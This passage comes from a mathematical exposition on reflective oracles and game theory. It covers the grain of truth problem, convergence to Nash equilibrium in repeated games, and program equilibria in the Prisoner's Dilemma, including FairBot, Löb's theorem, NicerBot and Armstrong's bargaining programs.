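- *Purity.* For every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the first gives probability above some fixed ε.
- *Consistency.* Each player has an approximate best response in the class.

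Matching Pennies shows why these conditions conflict. Suppose the first player, who wins if the coins match, has a best response s in the class. A player who randomises must be nearly indifferent between the actions it uses, so by purity we can take s to be deterministic. By symmetry, the second player can use the strategy that always plays the opposite of s. By learnability, the first player comes to predict this strategy and could win every round by matching it. But s loses every round against it, so s is not a best response.

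Norman's *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) weakens these conditions by showing that convergence only requires players to be able to learn optimal play, rather than every strategy in the class. This weaker condition is consistent in many of the games Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games.

Foster and Young's result does not depend on a class of strategies or on Bayesian beliefs. In their version of Matching Pennies, the loser buys the winner an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fall. Each player's tastes for these prizes are drawn at random from a continuous range before the first round, and the other player does not know them.

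Players who care only about the current round randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them. After any given number of rounds there are finitely many possible histories, and so finitely many forecasts a player could have made. If tastes are drawn at random, the probability that they make the two sides exactly equal under one of these forecasts is zero. Both players therefore choose a side without randomising, so at least one of them makes a bad forecast in every round of Matching Pennies.

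Foster and Young extend the argument to players who care about the future and to any learning rule based on observed actions. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games whose equilibria all give every action positive probability. If one perturbs the payoffs slightly at random, then with probability 1 some player never learns to predict, and play does not come close to equilibrium. However, if each player best-responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves, the long-run frequencies of play approach the equilibrium, although the players' actual strategies do not.

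### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem with a reflective oracle in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues later worked out the case of a known repeated game. Their class consists of all strategies that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can carry out. This includes every strategy an ordinary program can compute, such as TitForTat and the grim triggers.

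The construction begins by listing the strategies in the class. Without an oracle, no program can list exactly the computable strategies, because no program can determine which others always produce a move. If a program might run forever, the probabilities of its moves can sum to less than one, and a reflective oracle assigns the remaining probability to moves. Every program then defines a strategy, so a list of all programs is a list of strategies. Each of these strategies belongs to the class, because some program can use the oracle to choose moves with exactly the same probabilities.

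The next step combines the whole list into one strategy. Give each strategy π a positive weight w_π, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Let π(x) be the probability that π gives to a player's sequence of moves x, with the other players' moves held fixed. Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy ζ in the class such that, for every π in the class and every x,

ζ(x) ≥ w_π · π(x).

They call ζ *dominant*, in a sense unrelated to dominant actions in a game. If the weights sum to 1 and a program can compute them, ζ can be the weighted average of all the strategies.

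The construction is harder for weights that favour short programs, which are common in the theory of prediction. One can approximate such weights only from below, and they add up to less than 1. The probability of the next move is the weighted sum for the longer sequence divided by the weighted sum for the shorter one. If the divisor is approximated from below, the estimated probability might be too large.

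Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a program Q that queries the oracle about itself. After the moves x, Q outputs the move a with probability

Σ w_π · π(xa) / ζ(x),

where the sum runs over all strategies in the class, and ζ is Q's own strategy as completed by the oracle. Q can find ζ(x) to any precision by binary search, without running itself. Completion only adds probability, so ζ(xa) is at least Σ w_π · π(xa), and ζ dominates every strategy in the sum.

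Domination limits how badly ζ can predict. Suppose the opponent's true strategy has weight 1/1000. If ζ gave each observed move only half the probability that the true strategy gave it, then after ten rounds ζ(x) would be 1/1024 of π(x), below the minimum of 1/1000 that domination requires. Errors of this size must therefore become rare, however long the game lasts.

Suppose a player uses ζ as its forecast of each opponent. A program with the oracle can estimate the value of every action under this forecast, and a query at the threshold 1/2 settles ties, as in the games of many moves discussed earlier. Such a program can therefore carry out the player's best response, so that response belongs to the class and ζ gives it positive weight. Since this is true of every player, all the priors contain a grain of truth at once. The players need not know each other's payoffs or assume that the others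 are rational.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now implies that, for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which the players' moves are distributed almost as in an *ε-Nash equilibrium* of the repeated game. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing each side about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic strategy among its best responses, so it never has a reason to randomise.

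The construction avoids Nachbar's result because that deterministic strategy is typically outside the class. To see that the class violates purity, let T₁, T₂, T₃, … be the list of programs, and consider a strategy that in round t queries the oracle on whether T_t is more likely to play heads than tails, then does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is some T_t, and in round t it takes an action to which the new strategy gives probability zero. The argument for Matching Pennies therefore fails when it replaces s with a deterministic strategy.

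Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because it holds for almost all payoffs drawn from a continuous range, whereas Wyeth and colleagues assume computable payoffs. There are only countably many of these, so a random draw has probability zero of producing one. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle's answers about programs that do not halt are flexible enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value. The solution requires computable payoffs and an oracle that all players share. If payoffs could be any real numbers, the impossibility result would still stand.

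### Players who do not know the game

The main theorem that Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 concerns agents that do not know what game they are playing, or even that other players exist. Each agent has a prior over all environments that a program with the oracle can simulate, and these environments can contain other agents of the same kind. They show that the mixture of all these environments is also in the class and that a program with the oracle can carry out a best response to it, so these priors also contain a grain of truth.

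This does not ensure that the agents learn to play well in an unknown game, because an agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play Matching Pennies without knowing it. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds. Each agent has a *dogmatic* prior, which makes it almost certain that any departure from its routine will bring a payoff of 0 forever. Since both win some of the time, neither departs from its routine. Yet either could win every round against the other's routine, the first by always playing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads.

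*Thompson sampling* adds the missing exploration. The agent draws one environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts optimally for it over a run of rounds. It then updates its beliefs and draws again. Each run lasts until the rounds after it carry only a small share of the weight that all future payoffs had when the run began. For example, if each round counts 9/10 as much as the one before, it takes 44 rounds to reduce the remaining weight to a hundredth. The agent lowers this share over time, so the runs become longer. Because it draws environments at random, the agent sometimes acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely, and does so for long enough to learn from the results.

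If all agents use Thompson sampling, then for every ε > 0 the probability that an agent's strategy is within ε of a best response converges to 1. With a limit-computable oracle, these strategies are also limit-computable, and the same strategies work in every computable game. The agents do not learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes, so the equilibrium they approach need not be subgame perfect.

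Leike and colleagues also stated that Bayesian players converge in a known repeated game, and that this follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the 2016 paper did not prove this result or construct the class of strategies the result requires, and it wrongly assumed that the players must know each other to be Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues prove the result in their own paper.

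| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| What a player is uncertain about | the others' strategies | the whole environment |
| How it chooses | best response to its beliefs | Thompson sampling |
| Result | play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium | each strategy becomes an ε-best response with probability approaching 1 |
| Proof | Wyeth and colleagues | Leike and colleagues |

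Wyeth and colleagues also give more complete proofs for unknown games and use the same class for agents that predict their own actions. They found that Thompson sampling needs a stronger assumption than Bayesian play in a known game, namely that the environments' weights add up to 1. Otherwise, drawing an environment may never finish. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but it is unclear whether the completed weights would add up to 1.

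### Learning part of a pattern

These theorems require the opponent's whole strategy to be in the class. *Fixed Points in Mortal Population Games*, a forum post, mentions another approach to the grain of truth problem, in which agents have only partial models of each other. Kusum proves that a predictor with a reflective oracle can also learn from partial models.

Kusum's predictor is a version of *Solomonoff induction*, which forecasts a sequence of bits by mixing hypotheses and giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Ordinary Solomonoff induction mixes hypotheses that a program can approximate from below, but computing its forecasts takes more power than this. Adding an ordinary oracle does not solve this, because it also enlarges the class of hypotheses to mix. With a reflective oracle, the same construction as for ζ places the mixture in the class it predicts.

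Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. For example, the odd bits could be a player's arbitrary moves and each even bit the reply of an opponent using TitForTat. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule if someone chooses the odd bits using the predictor's forecasts, but that a normalised version does learn it. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns all rules of this kind, and extends the result to rules that give only a probability for the next bit, a case that remains open for the ordinary predictor.

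The general theorem concerns a model that sets computable lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is 1. Where the model has nothing to offer, the bounds are 0 and 1. If the true process respects the bounds, the predictor's forecasts approach the permitted interval with probability 1. Let d_t be the distance between the forecast and the interval at step t. Then the expected value of d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + … is at most

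(K + C) · (ln 2)/2,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds and C is a constant. If K + C were 100, for instance, the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the interval would be at most about 3,500, however long the sequence.

To prove this, Kusum constructs a rival that copies the predictor's forecast if it lies within the bounds, and otherwise moves it to the nearest bound. A program with the oracle can compute the rival's forecasts, so the rival is in the class that the predictor dominates, which limits the rival's total advantage. But the rival has an expected gain over the predictor whenever the predictor's forecast is outside the bounds, so the forecast cannot often be far outside them.

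A similar argument shows that the forecasts are calibrated on every sequence, even one that no program could generate. For example, we can collect all the occasions when the predicted probability of a 1 is between 0.6 and 0.7, giving less weight to forecasts near the ends of that range. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted frequency of 1s on those occasions approaches the same range. These results are about prediction alone and do not show that players with partial models of each other would reach an equilibrium.

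Kusum also asks whether one predictor's forecasts can contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in the class. Domination does not guarantee this in general, and whether it holds for the predictor just described is an open question. But Kusum modifies that predictor so that it does hold. The new predictor encodes the hypotheses' forecasts in its own forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Each of these histories corresponds to one hypothesis and one point at which that hypothesis makes a forecast. If the hypothesis gives probability p that the next bit is 1 at that point, the new predictor's forecast after the corresponding history is 1/3 + p/3. Multiplying this by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers p.

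Any sequence passes through at most one of these histories, because each ends with the sequence's first 0. The change therefore affects at most one forecast in a sequence, and the new predictor gives every sequence at least a third of the probability that the old one gave, so it still dominates the class. Conversely, the class contains every hypothesis that a program can compute from the new predictor's forecasts, so it consists of exactly these hypotheses.

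### Which equilibrium the players reach

Players that predict each other accurately may still either cooperate or defect. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has equilibria in which they always cooperate and others in which they always defect, and the convergence theorems cover both. Which equilibrium the players reach can depend entirely on their priors, even when these priors include every strategy that a program with the oracle can carry out.

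To see this, suppose again that each round counts 3/4 as much as the one before, and that both players assign prior probability 0.9 to g₀, which always defects, and spread the other 0.1 over the whole class. While the opponent keeps defecting, g₀ predicts every move with certainty, so its probability never falls below 0.9. Cooperating in any round lowers a player's payoff in that round by 1. It can raise later payoffs only if the opponent is not using g₀, and then by at most 2 per round, for a discounted total of at most 6. The expected gain is therefore at most 0.1 · 6 = 0.6, which is less than the immediate loss of 1, so both players defect forever.

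Now let the priors give probability 0.9 to g_∞ instead. As long as both players cooperate, this probability never falls below 0.9 either. Cooperating until the opponent defects is worth at least

0.9 · 4 + 0.1 · (−1) = 3.5.

Defecting is worth at most 2 against g_∞, and at most 8 against any other strategy, since no player can get more than 2 in a round. Its expected value is therefore at most

0.9 · 2 + 0.1 · 8 = 2.6.

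In one case, both players cooperate forever and get a total of 4 each, while in the other they defect and get nothing, even though the game, the oracle and the class of strategies are the same and all the priors contain a grain of truth. The players who defect never find out that they could have done better, because their predictions about each other are correct.

Cooperation in this example also depends on how much the players care about later rounds. If each round counted less than half as much as the one before, cooperating forever would be worth less than 2, and even a player who was certain of facing g_∞ would defect at once.

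## Why the agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a best responder's beliefs about its opponent don't affect its choice. Cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The comparison machine requires utilities from 0 to 1, so we add 1 to every payoff and divide by 3.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
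|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2/3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 1/3 |

Let action 1 be cooperating, and suppose the other player cooperates with probability q. Then U(1) = 2q/3 and U(0) = 2q/3 + 1/3. Cooperating is worse by 1/3 whatever q is, so the comparison machine outputs 1 with probability

(−1/3 + 1)/2 = 1/3.

This probability is below 1/2, so every reflective oracle answers 0 and the agent defects. The probability does not depend on q, unlike in Matching Pennies and the Stag Hunt, where it depended on the other player and the agents' choices had to be consistent with each other. The agent therefore defects against every opponent, even if it has only a prior over the opponent's programs or if the two players consult different oracles.

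Taylor's correlated oracles, which can coordinate the players' actions, do not help either. Suppose such an oracle sometimes tells a player to cooperate, and the other player then cooperates with probability r. With the original payoffs, the player expects 2r − 1 from obeying and 2r from defecting. The player would gain by disobeying, so a reflective distribution never includes this advice. An action is *strictly dominated* if some other strategy is better whatever the other players do, and no correlated equilibrium uses such an action. As Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma as well as the only Nash equilibrium.

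### An opponent that copies

The oracle's predictions are already correct, so better predictions would not change the outcome. We can see why the agents defect by having the best responder A play against a program K that cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. K can do this using the procedure described earlier, which combines oracle queries with coin flips. An opponent that cooperates with probability p then has an expected payoff of 2p − p = p, which is 1 if it always cooperates and 0 if it always defects.

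The best responder, A, defects and gets a payoff of 0. To evaluate cooperating, A uses W_A(1), in which 1 replaces its output. But K queries the oracle about the program A, not about the substituted 1, so if A's real probability of cooperating is p, K cooperates with probability p in both W_A(0) and W_A(1). The expected payoff appears to be 2p for defecting and 2p − 1 for cooperating, so A defects. This makes p equal to 0, so K defects too.

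A correctly predicts that K will defect and that cooperating against a defector would bring −1. But in W_A(1), A cooperates and K defects, which could never happen with any program in A's place, because K cooperates with every program that is certain to cooperate. The best responder calculates 2q − p with q held constant, so the result falls as p rises. Against K, q always equals p, so the payoff rises with p.

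The defection therefore comes from the way the agent decides. A program with the same oracle and the same opponent could get 1 by always cooperating. Fallenstein and colleagues chose causal decision theory for A, and A's output does not cause K's action. K responds to a fact about A's program, which the oracle can report before A has produced any output. Critch points out that when programs read each other's code, a program can benefit from cooperating because its opponent has already predicted this from the code. He concludes that causal decision theory is inadequate for such programs.

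### Choosing a program instead of an action

The same rule has a different result when applied to choosing which program to submit. Suppose a designer knows the opponent will be K. Submitting the best responder gives a payoff of 0, and submitting a program that always cooperates gives 1. The choice of program does affect what K does, so a designer who considers only causal consequences will submit the cooperating program.

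Players in a program game face this choice. The theorem that best responders play exactly the Nash equilibria is about the base game, in which a player changes its action while the others' actions stay the same. In the program game, a player changes its program, and the other programs may respond to the change.

Two best responders are also an equilibrium of the program game. A best responder defects against everyone, so a player who submits something else can change only its own action, and cooperating would lower its payoff by 1. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium of the program game when each player submits a program that always takes its equilibrium action.

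The program game also has cooperative equilibria. If programs with a reflective oracle also receive each other's text, they can still check for exact copies, so two CliqueBots remain an equilibrium. This does not contradict the theorem, because a CliqueBot is not a best responder. A reflective oracle correctly predicts both CliqueBots and best responders, so agents with access to one can cooperate but do not have to.

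Duclaux and colleagues also identify a condition under which cooperation disappears from the program game. They say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that takes any action it likes, without changing the information the other program gets about it. If both players can do this, the pure program equilibria have exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. If a player's action is not a best response to the other player's action, it can switch to a program that takes a better action and looks the same to the opponent. The opponent's action does not change, so the player gains by switching, and the original programs were not an equilibrium.

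A best responder evaluates each action a using W_A(a), which changes its action but not what others learn about it. It therefore treats its deviations as always undetectable. This is a mistake against CliqueBot, which detects any change in the agent's text, and against K, which detects any change in its probability of cooperating.

Agents can cooperate without identifying their opponents perfectly. Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria among eight programs that receive a partial signal about which program they face. Each program cooperates if the signal makes it likely enough that the opponent is one it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 0.8 and the signals reflected how programs behave, every equilibrium led to mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared. When the programs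 required certainty, full cooperation was possible only if the signal identified the opponent exactly.

### The case for defection

One can accept all of this and still think that the best responder chooses rationally. Both programs are already fixed when it acts. Because A is a best responder, K will defect, and cooperating would only lower A's payoff by 1. A's designer would have done better to submit a different program, but defecting is still the best action available to A.

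Critch gives a strong form of the standard argument, in which the payoffs already include everything the players care about, such as their reputations, and the game is played only once. Defecting is then better whatever the opponent does, so mutual defection is widely considered inevitable between rational players. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, also treats defection as dominant in a one-shot game when the players are opaque to each other.

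Defecting is also the best policy against opponents that do not react. Against a program that always cooperates, a program that defects gets 2, while one that cooperates gets only 1. Binmore, who rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, thought that rational behaviour should include "the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues quote this passage in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Although they want programs to cooperate with each other, they agree that a program should defect against an unconditional cooperator. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could "defect" by mutating into a form that puts its host in hospital, but it is very unlikely to do so. Formally, this can be a Prisoner's Dilemma with an opponent that cooperates, yet nobody would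 feel obliged to repay the virus by spreading it.

A single bad result also isn't enough to reject a program, because no program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues point out that for any program X, one can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. One could also write an opponent that cooperates only with programs whose text exactly matches the best responder's, and the best responder would then get a payoff of 2.

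The loss against K is harder to dismiss. K is a *behaviour-only program*, which means that it responds only to its opponent's probability of cooperating and ignores the opponent's text and reasoning. The best responder therefore does badly against K purely because of how the best responder behaves. The dominance argument is sound for the base game, where a player's action does not affect the opponent's. It does not extend to the choice of a program, because no program is dominant in the program game. The best reply to a CliqueBot is another CliqueBot, but any program that defects against an unconditional cooperator is a best reply to it.

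### FairBot

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies, so Barasz and colleagues looked for a program that would cooperate on the basis of an opponent's behaviour. Their *FairBot* cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can express facts about programs by encoding the programs as numbers. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements about the programs, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot turns into an algorithm the rule "cooperate exactly when the opponent does", which Rubinstein had found too vague.

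Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show. This is not obvious, because each seems to wait for a proof that the other will cooperate, which suggests that neither finds one and both defect. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The statement that Peano Arithmetic proves φ is written □φ. Löb's theorem is that if Peano Arithmetic proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true"), then it proves φ.

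Let φ be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both cooperate. This follows from their code, so Peano Arithmetic can prove □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it also proves φ. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself.

Löb's theorem itself has a short proof, which uses a sentence that refers to itself much as the liar does:

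1. Construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", or □ψ → φ.
2. If ψ has a proof, Peano Arithmetic can check that proof and so prove □ψ. From ψ and □ψ it can derive φ. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, it also proves □φ → φ. Combining the two gives □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so Peano Arithmetic has now proved ψ. It can therefore prove □ψ as well.
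5. Steps 3 and 4 together give φ.

Mutual defection between two FairBots had seemed as consistent as mutual cooperation, since if both defect, there is no true statement of cooperation to prove. Barasz and colleagues explain that they cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Duclaux and colleagues study the reverse of FairBot, a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the argument that two FairBots cooperate gives a proof that two copies of this program defect.

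They also solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets its mirror image. Swapping the two actions in both programs turns each program into the other, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot cannot cooperate while its opponent defects, so it defects and the mirror image cooperates.

A search through all possible proofs might never end. Critch therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two FairBots that consider only proofs shorter than k characters will cooperate if k is large enough. Levine lists as an open problem how large k must be, and whether it grows only polynomially with program length. Duclaux and colleagues have since used the proof checker Lean to verify the result for these bounded FairBots.

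Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they use different systems of axioms. The table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column.

| | Always cooperates | Best responder | CliqueBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Best responder | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
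| CliqueBot | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| FairBot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two copies of a program are in equilibrium here if no entry in that program's column is higher than the payoff they get against each other. This holds for CliqueBot, FairBot and the best responder, but not for the program that always cooperates. Two FairBots are also in equilibrium when every possible program is available, because FairBot cooperates only if its opponent does, so no opponent can get more than 1.

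Duclaux and colleagues found further signs of FairBot's importance when their eight programs had full information about each other. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both players chose the bounded FairBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appeared in all of these equilibria. They also simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. All the populations they sampled ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium.

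FairBot does not exploit programs that always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues corrected this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates. They showed that the extra test is necessary, because a program of this type that considers only what it can prove about its opponent's action towards itself, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

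Barasz and colleagues asked whether intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and answered "In a word, no, not yet", because their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may require intractably long computations. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about some opponents, such as large neural networks.

### The same rule with an oracle

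A reflective oracle can predict such opponents without a proof. The natural counterpart of FairBot queries the oracle to check whether its opponent cooperates with probability above some threshold t, such as 1/2, and cooperates if the answer is 1.

Suppose two of these programs meet, with the same threshold t between 0 and 1. By the same reasoning as in the Stag Hunt, there are three fixed points: both programs defect, both cooperate with probability t, or both cooperate for certain. Each player gets 0, t or 1 respectively. Each fixed point occurs with some reflective oracle, so mutual defection is as consistent as mutual cooperation.

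FairBot avoids this because failing to find a proof of cooperation is not a proof of defection. Barasz and colleagues show that when programs' actions depend on what is provable in this way, their rules have only one solution. By contrast, an oracle's answer of 0 is as self-confirming as an answer of 1. According to Barasz and colleagues, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge had met a similar difficulty with programs whose actions depend on each other's outputs. In many interesting cases, there were several fixed points or none. A reflective oracle guarantees at least one because it can randomise, but there can still be several.

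Changing the threshold does not rule out mutual defection. Even at t = 0, when any positive probability of cooperation is enough, two programs that never cooperate satisfy the oracle's conditions.

An opponent can also exploit the threshold by cooperating just often enough to exceed it. With t = 1/2, a program that cooperates with probability 0.51 makes its opponent cooperate for certain. The first program gets 2 − 0.51 = 1.49, while its opponent gets 2 · 0.51 − 1 = 0.02. So two programs with this threshold are not an equilibrium of the program game, even with an oracle that makes them cooperate with each other.

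Raising the threshold shrinks this advantage, and at t = 1 it disappears. But the oracle may then answer 0 even about a program that always cooperates, since that program's probability of cooperating equals the threshold. Copying the opponent's probability, as K does, avoids the sharp cut-off, but two copies of K can still both defect. One remedy is to make the program sometimes cooperate outright, as NicerBot does. *Cooperative oracles introduction* outlines another, which is to choose, from the many reflective oracles, one that gives the players a better outcome.

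## Programs that cooperate by copying the other player's probability

The copying program K cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. If it found that probability by running its opponent instead of consulting an oracle, two copies playing each other would never finish. In a podcast interview (Filan 2026, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*), the host Daniel Filan remarks that copying could work with reflective oracles, "depending on the reflective oracle".

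When two copies of K play each other, the outcome depends on the oracle. Their probabilities of cooperating, p and q, must be equal, and every equal pair is a fixed point that occurs with some reflective oracle. Each player then gets 2p − p = p, which ranges from 0 if both defect to 1 if both cooperate.

Most of these outcomes are not equilibria of the program game. Suppose the oracle makes two copies of K cooperate half the time, so that each player gets 0.5. A player who switches to a program that always cooperates gets 1, because K copies the new program's probability. Two copies of K are a program equilibrium only if the oracle makes them cooperate with certainty.

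### NicerBot

Jessica Taylor proposed a small change to K in a forum comment. *NicerBot* cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. When two NicerBots meet, their probabilities must satisfy

p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

The equations are easier to solve for the probabilities of defecting, which are 1 − p and 1 − q:

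1 − p = (1 − ε)(1 − q) and 1 − q = (1 − ε)(1 − p).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1 − p = (1 − ε)²(1 − p). Since (1 − ε)² is less than 1, this holds only if 1 − p = 0, so p = 1 and q = 1. Two NicerBots therefore cooperate with certainty under every reflective oracle, however small ε is.

For example, let ε be 0.1, and suppose the first player cooperated with probability 0.5. The second would then cooperate with probability 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55. But the first player would then have to cooperate with probability 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.55 = 0.595, not 0.5. Any starting probability below 1 leads to a similar contradiction. Full cooperation is still the only fixed point if the players use different values of ε, as long as at least one value is positive. One player can therefore use K, for which ε is 0.

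To check that two NicerBots are a program equilibrium, suppose one player submits some other program, which cooperates with probability q against NicerBot. NicerBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so the other program's payoff is

2(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is below 1/2, this payoff rises with q to a maximum of 1 at q = 1. Another NicerBot gets 1, so no program does better. If ε is above 1/2, the payoff falls as q rises, and a program that always defects gets 2ε, which is more than 1.

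The limit on ε depends on the game. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Oesterheld used in 2022, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, and two NicerBots are an equilibrium for any positive ε up to 2/3. In general, if cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, the equilibrium requires (1 − ε)b ≥ c, so that a cooperator gains at least as much from being copied as it loses by cooperating.

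The table shows the payoffs for ε = 0.1 against four opponents.

| Opponent | NicerBot's probability of cooperating | NicerBot's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another NicerBot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| Always defects | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

As the last row shows, NicerBot still cooperates with probability ε against an opponent that always defects, so it gets −ε and the defector gets 2ε. A designer can make this loss as small as desired by choosing a small enough ε, but cannot remove it, because NicerBot with ε = 0 is K.

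In *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, Scott Garrabrant describes a version of NicerBot that cooperates with probability q + ε, capped at 1, and objects that it is not a best response to itself. An opponent can cooperate with probability 1 − ε and still receive full cooperation, for a payoff of 2 − (1 − ε) = 1 + ε. Taylor's version avoids this problem because it always cooperates less when q drops slightly.

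NicerBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would bring 2 instead of 1. In the interview, Oesterheld says this may not be a mistake, because the other player might choose at random from a list of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates with programs that cooperate with the first, the third cooperates with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. An opponent that defects against the first program gains if it meets that program but loses if it meets the second. This reason would not apply to an object that nobody designed with other players in mind, such as a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

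### Moving towards outcomes that both players prefer

Taylor's comment was a reply to a post by Stuart Armstrong, who had designed programs for a wider range of games. Armstrong's first program uses the oracle to estimate both players' probabilities to within a small error δ. It then checks whether both players would gain if each became slightly more likely to take some particular action. If so, the program takes its own action from that pair with probability ε, which is much larger than δ, and with probability 1 − ε it acts according to the probabilities it estimated for itself. If not, it always acts according to those probabilities.

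In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players gain if each raises its probability of cooperating by the same small amount, since each gains twice as much from the other's increase as it loses from its own. If p and q were both clearly below 1, the program would cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, which is more than p, so the oracle's answers would be wrong. So at any fixed point, at least one player cooperates with near certainty. These outcomes are the game's Pareto optima, apart from the small error.

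But the program can reach a Pareto optimum that is very bad for it. Against an opponent that always defects, it can reach one only by cooperating, which gives it about −1 and its opponent about 2. Armstrong therefore added a guard: the program defects if its expected payoff is clearly below its minimax value, which is 0 here. Against a constant defector, the guarded program cooperates only with a probability of about the same size as δ. Two copies of it still cannot settle on mutual defection, because their expected payoffs of 0 would not trigger the guard and both would move towards cooperation. They end at a Pareto optimum that gives each player at least about 0. Both may cooperate fully, or one may cooperate fully while the other cooperates half the time, for payoffs of 0 and 1.5.

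A player who wants a larger share might raise the guard so that the program defects whenever it expects less than 0.5. If both players do this, mutual defection becomes consistent again. When the oracle's answers imply that both will defect, both programs expect 0, so they defect and the answers are correct.

Armstrong's remedy was to define a region of acceptable outcomes that includes mutual defection. For instance, a program could defect whenever it would get less than 0.8 times its opponent's payoff. Two programs with this rule reach a Pareto optimum at which neither gets less than 0.8 times what the other gets. If one requires at least 1.2 times the other's payoff instead, they can still reach an outcome acceptable to both, with payoffs of about 1.06 for the more demanding program and 0.87 for the other. But if both require this, the only outcome that meets both requirements is 0 for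 each, and the programs almost always defect.

In the Stag Hunt from earlier, where a hare is worth 3/4, Armstrong's programs may keep hunting hares. Raising both players' probabilities of hunting the stag by the same small amount helps them only when those probabilities already add up to more than 3/4, so two players who always hunt hares would both lose by it. A program can be written to hunt the stag up to 3/4 of the time on its own, which is enough to get Armstrong's first program to join in. However, against a player who always hunts hares, this program gets only 3/16 instead of 3/4. Armstrong concluded that making a program do better against some opponents tends to make it do worse against others.

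### Whether such a program can be completely safe

K is never exploited but may defect against itself, while NicerBot always cooperates with itself but loses a little to defectors. According to a comment under Garrabrant's post *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining*, the post grew out of an attempt to find a program with neither weakness, or to prove that none exists. Such a program would cooperate with itself whatever reflective oracle it uses, and would never be exploited in expectation, even by ε. Nobody settled the question in the thread, and it is not among the open problems that Oesterheld described to Filan in 2026.

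The answer is no for behaviour-only programs, which respond only to the other player's probability of cooperating. Suppose a behaviour-only program B is never exploited, meaning its expected payoff is never below the 0 it could get by defecting.

1. Against an opponent that always defects, B gets −p if it cooperates with probability p. To avoid a loss, it must have p = 0. So B always defects when the other player's probability of cooperating is 0.
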